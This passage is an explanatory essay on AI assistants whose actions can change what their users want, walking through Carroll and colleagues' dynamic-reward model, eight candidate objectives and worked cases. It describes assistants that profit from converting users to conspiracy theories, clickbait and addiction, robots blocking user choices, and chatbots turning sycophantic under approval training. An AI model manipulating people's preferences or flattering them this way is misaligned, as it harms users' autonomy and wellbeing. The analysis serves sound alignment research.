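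Russell's alternative is a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. These principles don't specify whether the machine should realise a person's past, present or future preferences, a problem Russell recognises. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites his book in noting that supporters of aligning AI with human preferences acknowledge preference change as a difficulty, along with combining different people's preferences and inferring preferences from behaviour.

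In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell distinguishes two problems. The philosophical one is how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change over time, for which he refers to Pettigrew. The practical one is how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A fixed θ seems to remove that incentive, because a machine that plans as if preferences never change has no reason to try to change them. But its actions can still change them as a side effect, and it will then mistake the change for new evidence about what the person wanted all along.

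## Choosing an objective for an assistant that can change its user

To study assistants that gain by changing what people want, we need a model in which the assistant's actions can change θ. Carroll and colleagues build one from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step, a machine takes an action, moves to a new state with a probability that depends on its old state and the action, and receives a reward. It looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps H, called the *horizon*.

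The *dynamic-reward* version of the model has five parts:

- a set of states, s, which describe the world outside the person
- a set of values that the reward parameter θ can take
- a set of actions, a, for the assistant
- a transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the assistant does a
- a reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), for each θ, which gives the score that a person with that θ would give the step

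Each reward function assigns a reward to every step, including steps at which the person has a different θ. The model can therefore represent a person's current views on how an assistant should treat them after they change.

In this model, θ covers everything in a person's mind that affects how they score a step, including beliefs and moods, because current methods of learning rewards from people can't reliably separate these from preferences. θ can therefore change without a change in the person's fundamental preferences.

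### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob doesn't want his assistant to show him conspiracy theories, and he wouldn't want it to even if he came to believe them. If the assistant does show him some, he becomes a believer and wants to see more. If it then does nothing, he returns to his original views. His two selves score the assistant's actions as follows:

| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
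|---|---|---|
| Bob the sceptic | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the believer | −100 | 100 |

The sceptic thinks the assistant should never show the theories, and the believer thinks it should always show them. Carroll and colleagues call a process like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach.

In the model, we judge whether an assistant has changed Bob by comparing what happens with his *natural evolution*, which is how θ would have changed had the assistant done nothing. A policy *influences* Bob if it alters the probabilities of the paths that θ could take, relative to his natural evolution. An objective creates an *incentive* to influence him if every policy that is best by that objective does so. These definitions don't require the assistant to intend the change or imply that the change is bad, since a good tutor also influences a student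 in this sense.

Suppose the assistant maximises *real-time reward*, in which Bob scores each step by the views he holds at that step. He starts as a sceptic, so he scores the first conspiracy theory −100, but he scores each later one +100.

| Horizon | Total if it always does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
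| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

If the assistant plans for three or more steps, it converts the sceptic. His objection counts only in the first step, because by the second he is no longer a sceptic.

If the sceptic scored conversion far below −100, as a defender of real-time reward might suggest, the believer could raise his own score in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. The totals also assume a common scale, which is as hard to justify here as it was for Aneri's two selves. If we divide the believer's scores by 20, converting Bob earns 5 a step instead of 100 and never gives a higher total than not converting him.

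An assistant that maximizes real-time reward may influence a person even when all of that person's selves would rather it didn't. In another of the paper's examples, the present self gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the self that influence would create gives 25 and 20, so both prefer being left alone. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50. Influencing them for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the second self scores both options higher. This is a serious objection to real-time reward, unless the higher scores mean that the second self is better off.

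### Putting θ in the state

We might try to avoid the problem by including θ in the state and using a single reward function, R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′). But at the step when Bob converts, θ is the sceptic and θ′ is the believer, and the function still has to produce one number. The most natural choice is the score given by θ, Bob as he is when the assistant acts. This is real-time reward again, so the assistant converts him. If we don't specify which θ gives the score, we haven't answered the original question.

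Scoring each step only by the current θ also leaves out the sceptic's most important objection. He minds the prospect of spending years as a contented believer, as well as being shown the first conspiracy theory.

Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any objective that scores whole histories of states, actions and values of θ. In their construction, the state records everything that has happened so far, and the machine receives its whole reward at the end. Someone must choose the objective before it can be represented this way.

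### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight objectives. In this table, r_t(θ) is the score that a person with θ would give step t. The person's actual θ is θ_0 at the start, θ_t at step t, and θ_H after the last step.

| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Reason for choosing it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r_t(θ_t) | The self who lives through a moment should judge it | It rewards turning people into selves who give higher scores |
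| Final | Σ r_t(θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | It ignores all earlier selves, so converting Bob pays even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial | Σ r_t(θ_0) | If later preferences don't count, there seems to be no reason to change them | It can hold people to old preferences, and can still change them as a side effect |
| Natural-shifts | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ, if the assistant does nothing) × r_t(θ) | People should be able to develop as they would have without the assistant | It doesn't help people develop better than they would alone, and can still cause harmful changes |
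| Constrained real-time | Σ r_t(θ_t), allowing only policies that keep θ's natural evolution | Real-time reward seems safe if influence is impossible | It may allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | r_t(θ_t), for the current step only | An assistant that ignores the future can't plan to profit from changing people | It can still influence them, and is worse at tasks that need planning |
| Privileged | Σ r_t(θ*), for one chosen θ* | One set of preferences is the right one | Someone has to choose θ*, and serving it can move the person away from it |
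| ParetoUD | No total. Every reachable θ must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing, and no other such policy may be better for one θ without being worse for another | None of the person's possible selves should lose out because the assistant exists | It may allow nothing except doing nothing |

Some of these objectives resemble rules that philosophers have proposed for people. Initial reward is close to the present-only rule, and final reward is close to the future-only rule. Real-time reward is close to adding up how well each moment satisfies the preferences the person holds at that moment. Pettigrew's weighted average isn't one of the eight, though a designer could write it in the same notation.

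Some objectives also resemble current practice. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished answers, which is closer to final reward. This method can reward flattery or hiding information if that wins over the person judging. These resemblances are loose, because the developers weren't modelling changes in θ, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the match depends on simplifying assumptions, such as what counts as a step.

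### Derek and the poet's life

Initial reward seems to protect Bob, because the sceptic would judge every step, but it doesn't always work. In the paper's second main example, adapted from a case of Parfit's, Derek does nothing about his greatest ambition, which is to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet, he would hate it and score each further step of that life at −10.

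Suppose, for illustration, that ambitious Derek gives 10 to each step of being encouraged. Over ten steps, encouraging him earns 100 by initial reward. But he spends nine of those steps as an unhappy poet who gives each step −10, so his real-time total is 10 − 90 = −80. The assistant gains nothing from changing him. It changes him because the only way to satisfy his first preference is to put him in a life that replaces it. We could make the gap between the two totals as large as we like by making the poet's life worse.

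This table shows what each objective recommends for Bob and Derek.

| Objective | Bob, starting as a sceptic | Derek, starting with his ambition |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural-shifts | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
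| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen θ* | Depends on the chosen θ* |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The strangest recommendation comes from final reward in Derek's case. If he regains his old ambition when the encouragement stops, the assistant should make him a poet for as long as possible, then let the ambition return so that he approves of having been one. Natural-shifts reward fails because it judges his life by the ambition he would have kept if the assistant had left him alone, even though he now hates that life.

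Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD give good answers for both men, but only by telling the assistant to do nothing.

### Reward lock-in

Initial reward protects Bob only if the assistant first learns his preferences while he is a sceptic. If it meets him as a believer, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then loses his belief by chance, the assistant will convert him back, because it still judges each step by the preferences he had when they met. This reward lock-in is worse than slow learning because Bob's assistant works to prevent him from wanting something else, while Rosa's was only late to notice that she did.

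Measuring people's preferences again at regular intervals may not solve the problem. If Bob still believes in conspiracy theories whenever the assistant asks him, he will again say that he wants more of them.

Lock-in can also prevent people from discovering new interests. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person and a robot who cook soup together in a video game. The person enjoys delivering plates and has no interest in handling onions, but they come to enjoy whatever they do. Suppose the person is about to drop an onion in a pot because it is on their way. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to block them, since they might start to enjoy handling onions and deliver fewer plates.

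A robot that maximises real-time reward would do the opposite. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who likes carrying onions gets more enjoyment from each soup than one who likes carrying plates. The robot therefore has a reason to block the plates until the person gives up and starts carrying onions. Nobody ran this as an experiment, but it shows that ordinary helpfulness can lead a robot to prevent a change that the person might have welcomed or to force one that they didn't ask for.

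### The same numbers, a different verdict

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her digital personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energised and rates nudges 100 and being left alone −100, even on days when she is tired.

Diana's scores and the transitions between her two selves are the same as Bob's, so any objective that uses only this information must treat them the same way. Real-time reward converts Bob and nudges Diana, while ParetoUD leaves both alone. Many people would want to protect Bob but nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that if this is right, no single objective of this kind can do both.

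One reply is that the scores are incomplete, because a good enough description of Bob's and Diana's preferences would show how they differ. Perhaps tired Diana would be grateful for a nudge, while Bob would never be grateful for conspiracy theories. This is probably true of real people. But the designer would have to learn it from the same people through the same imperfect methods, which could easily produce similar scores for both.

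The argument matters most for general assistants, which serve both Bob and Diana. Privileged reward could work well for a product with a single purpose, such as a personal trainer, because someone who signs up for one has already said which self they want it to serve. In general, the designer needs to know how a change came about, which Ammann's account of legitimate change is meant to assess.

### Why the planning horizon doesn't solve it

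An assistant that plans only one step ahead won't convert Bob, so it may seem that designers could prevent influence by making assistants short-sighted. In the other direction, Carroll and colleagues prove a result about long horizons and real-time reward. Their Theorem 1 covers a simple case with these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and chance plays no part.
- θ has two values, and the person starts with the original one.
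- The person changes only if the assistant takes a particular action in a particular state, which it is able to reach.
- The person can't change back.

Suppose some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it. Then, by the theorem, every policy that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon changes the person.

The reason is that the loss from changing someone is fixed, while the gain grows with every later step. If the change loses C in total and then gains d more per step, it comes out ahead after about C/d steps. Bob's case doesn't meet the last condition, because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies. Converting him loses 110 at the first step compared with doing nothing, then gains 90 at each later step, so two later steps are enough. A stronger objection would only delay the conversion. If the sceptic gave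 −10,000 to the first conspiracy theory instead of −100, converting him would come out ahead from a horizon of 113 steps, which an assistant that acts once a day would reach in less than four months.

A short horizon is also dangerous, as the paper illustrates with clickbait. A misleading headline gets more clicks today than an honest one, but the reader trusts the site less afterwards. A system that looks one step ahead will choose the misleading headline, because the loss of trust comes later. A system that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system with a longer horizon could also discover how to make people addicted, which takes many steps.

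A longer horizon can therefore give the assistant time for slower kinds of influence, give it longer to benefit from them, and let it take into account harms that appear late. For a particular kind of influence, these effects can cancel out at some horizons and not at others. In one of the paper's examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on.

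| Horizon | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influencing the user helps the system achieve its objective only at horizons from 6 to 15. A designer who tested the system only at horizons of 5 and 16 would conclude that it had no incentive to influence anyone.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it chose each one to maximise predicted watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if developers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, it will move towards the policy that a long-term planner would choose. Their argument assumes accurate predictions and a stable environment. Real platforms have neither, so it's unclear how close they come to that policy. Still, a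 system that makes one choice at a time may not be short-sighted.

### Giving every possible self a veto

Most of the other objectives try to remove influence or decide whose judgment should count. ParetoUD instead allows influence if every self the person could become thinks it is at least as good as the assistant doing nothing. UD stands for *unambiguous desirability*, and "Pareto" refers to the second condition in the table, which excludes a policy if another would be better for one self and no worse for the others.

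ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The assistant could persuade Taylor to choose either career, or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, so no policy is best for every self. But all of Taylor's selves, including the one who can't decide, agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to encourage either career.

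ParetoUD doesn't specify which career to encourage. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later work could use methods from voting theory to share the gains between the selves fairly. The current version has the advantage of not needing a common scale, because each self uses only its own scale to compare a policy with doing nothing. Dividing the believer's scores by 20 therefore wouldn't change the result.

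ParetoUD gives too many selves a veto. It counts every θ that the assistant could bring about by any policy, including those it could reach only through manipulation, so Bob the believer has a veto over how the assistant treats Bob the sceptic, even if nobody ever converts the sceptic. The sceptic would welcome help learning to check sources, but the assistant couldn't give it if the believer would object. An assistant with more power to manipulate people may therefore have fewer ways to help them, because it could create more selves who might object.

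One response is to count only selves that the person could reach in acceptable ways. This seems better, but the designer would then have to judge which ways are acceptable, and ParetoUD was meant to avoid that kind of judgment.

### What the model assumes

The paper assumes that the designer knows every θ a person could reach and how each action would change it. In practice, the designer would have to learn this by observing many people and assuming that those with the same θ change in similar ways. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because the objectives conflict even then. That is right about choosing an objective, but for someone building an assistant, the missing knowledge matters more for some objectives than others. Initial reward needs only one measurement of a person's preferences, whereas natural-shifts reward needs a prediction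 of how they would have changed without the assistant, which nobody can observe for a person who has an assistant.

The second assumption is that doing nothing is a meaningful option. What this means is clear for a personal trainer, but a social media feed has to show something, and any choice may affect the reader. In the clickbait example, the paper treats ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice it describes as somewhat arbitrary. Even asking people what they want can change their answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite a classic finding that people like a medical treatment more if they hear its survival rate than if they hear its death rate, although the two rates give the same information. Similarly, the way an assistant words a question to Rosa about her weekends may affect her answer.

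The natural evolution of a user's preferences also isn't necessarily good. Suppose Bob's cousin would persuade him to believe conspiracy theories if the assistant did nothing. An assistant with the constrained real-time objective must leave the probability of that change as it is, so it can't help Bob see through his cousin's arguments. The rule treats the influence of cousins, advertisers and other companies' machines as natural.

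The third assumption is that people have no direct preferences about which preferences to have. The reward function scores a step by the state of the world and the assistant's action, but not by the resulting θ. Giang would like to care less about seriousness, but he can't express this wish directly. He can only give a high score to the evenings with Gail that would change him. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes in θ directly. Giang could then express his wish, and Bob could object to becoming a believer as well as to seeing the theories. This wouldn't resolve disagreements between earlier and later selves about which changes are good, since Bob may be pleased, once he is a believer, that he converted.

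The examples are also very simple and use invented numbers. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. A designer could reasonably accept an objective that fails for Derek if people like him are rare, and the paper offers no evidence on how common they are.

### Evidence that machines change what people want

Some of the evidence from recommender systems comes from simulation. In 2022, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell published a method for estimating the preference shifts that a recommender causes and penalising it for them. In simulated experiments, they inferred users' preferences from their histories and learned how those preferences changed. Simulated users let researchers compare a recommender's effect with what would have happened without it, but these users change in the way the researchers programmed. The study is therefore evidence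 that measuring influence is possible in principle, but it can't establish how much real feeds influence people. Carroll and colleagues still consider it an open question whether real recommenders have learned harmful long-term strategies.

Experiments with language models have measured changes in real people. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, summarise three of them:

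- In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people who wrote with the help of a model that favoured one side of a policy issue shifted their own views measurably.
- Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person.
- Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

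These results are good evidence that a conversation with a machine can change people's opinions, and that some of the changes last. They are weaker evidence about preferences, because someone who stops believing a conspiracy theory may have the same values as before and simply know more. The studies also tested short interactions, whereas the model is about what an assistant might do over hundreds of steps. And the researchers set out to measure persuasion, so the studies don't show that a system rewarded for something else, such as clicks, would learn to persuade people as a means to it.

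A more direct sign of that is *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people or agree with them. Developers don't ask for it, but we would expect it if they train chatbots on people's approval. Carroll and colleagues describe sycophancy and clickbait as consistent with their model, but both could have simpler explanations. A chatbot that agrees with someone may be trying to match their preferences rather than change them.

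The study by Costello and colleagues is also a useful test of the objectives because it reverses Bob's case. Suppose a man believes a conspiracy theory and would keep believing it if his assistant did nothing. He doesn't want the assistant to argue with him, but he would be glad afterwards if it did. If his two selves give the same scores as Diana's, the objectives that protect Bob also protect this man's false belief. Under initial, natural-shifts, constrained real-time and myopic reward and ParetoUD, the assistant should not argue. It should try only under real-time reward, final reward, or privileged reward with the right θ*.

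A real participant who agrees to the conversation probably wouldn't give it a score of −100, so ParetoUD might permit it. But the example shows that an objective that protects people from all influence also stops the assistant from correcting their mistakes.

### Proposals for governing the change

Two proposals from 2026 try to control how people's preferences change instead of choosing one self to serve. Kanwal and Tran call theirs Constructive Alignment, because they think people construct their preferences through interaction with other people and with tools. They treat a person's preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. An assistant's actions change both the world and these layers, and the designer's task is to keep the changes within acceptable limits. According to the proposal, a person's preferences should develop in a way that is:

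- coherent
- endorsed by the person on reflection
- based on good evidence
- protected from manipulation
- empowering for the person when the future is uncertain

These conditions use information that Carroll's reward functions leave out, so they can distinguish Bob from Diana. Conspiracy theories are a poor basis for changing someone's views, whereas Diana learns what being active is like by exercising. The layers would also let a designer set stricter limits on anything that might change Diana's values than on what might change her taste in music.

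But the conditions can conflict. Brenda's conversion in front of the *Pietà* was a sharp break with her life as an atheist, so it may not be coherent, but she endorsed it completely. A designer would need to know which condition matters more, and who decides whether the evidence was good. The proposal gives better questions to ask about a change than the eight objectives do, but its conditions do not yet form an objective that a machine can maximise.

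Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, instead model how assistants might affect the values of a whole society. They represent a user's values as a point, V, and the assistant's model of those values as another point, M. At each step, M moves part of the way towards V:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) × M(t) + λ × V(t)

Here λ is how quickly the assistant learns. The user's values also change. They fluctuate at random, drift towards those of the user's neighbours, and adapt to E, the values that best suit current social conditions. The assistant also pulls them towards M with strength α. Since M is based on the user's earlier behaviour, this pulls the user towards their past values.

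The size of the effect is easy to work out if we leave out the random fluctuations and the neighbours. Suppose E moves at a steady speed, v, and the user adapts to it at a rate of w. Once everything moves at the same speed, M must be v/λ behind V, and the distance between the user's values and E is:

(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, α is 0 and the distance is v/w. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.02, the user ends up 11 times as far behind as they would be without an assistant. If the assistant learns ten times faster, so that λ is also 0.2, they are only twice as far behind. An assistant with a strong influence therefore needs to learn quickly, or it will hold its user back. Tomašev and colleagues likewise conclude that fixed alignment risks locking in values and that adaptive alignment reduces this risk.

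Their model also shows why users might not notice. A user's probability of using the assistant depends on how close V is to M, not on how well either suits current conditions. If the user and the assistant fall behind current conditions together, the user will keep trusting the assistant. The paper calls this a *trust trap* and compares it to a filter bubble, in which people mostly see views they already hold.

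The model's main limitation is that it assumes there is a set of values that best suits current conditions, and measures people's success by how close their values are to it. On this measure, Pettigrew's campaigner does badly by refusing to accept an oppressive society, and the assistant that strengthens their resolve helps cause lock-in. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change may sometimes be a moral necessity, so the model can't be used to decide when an assistant should help someone adapt.

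Faster learning also doesn't protect people from bad influences. In the model, an assistant with a high λ soon adopts its user's values, however the user came to have them. If Bob's cousin persuades him that the moon landings were faked, an assistant that learns slowly will pull him back towards his old views for a while, and one that learns quickly will adopt his new ones.
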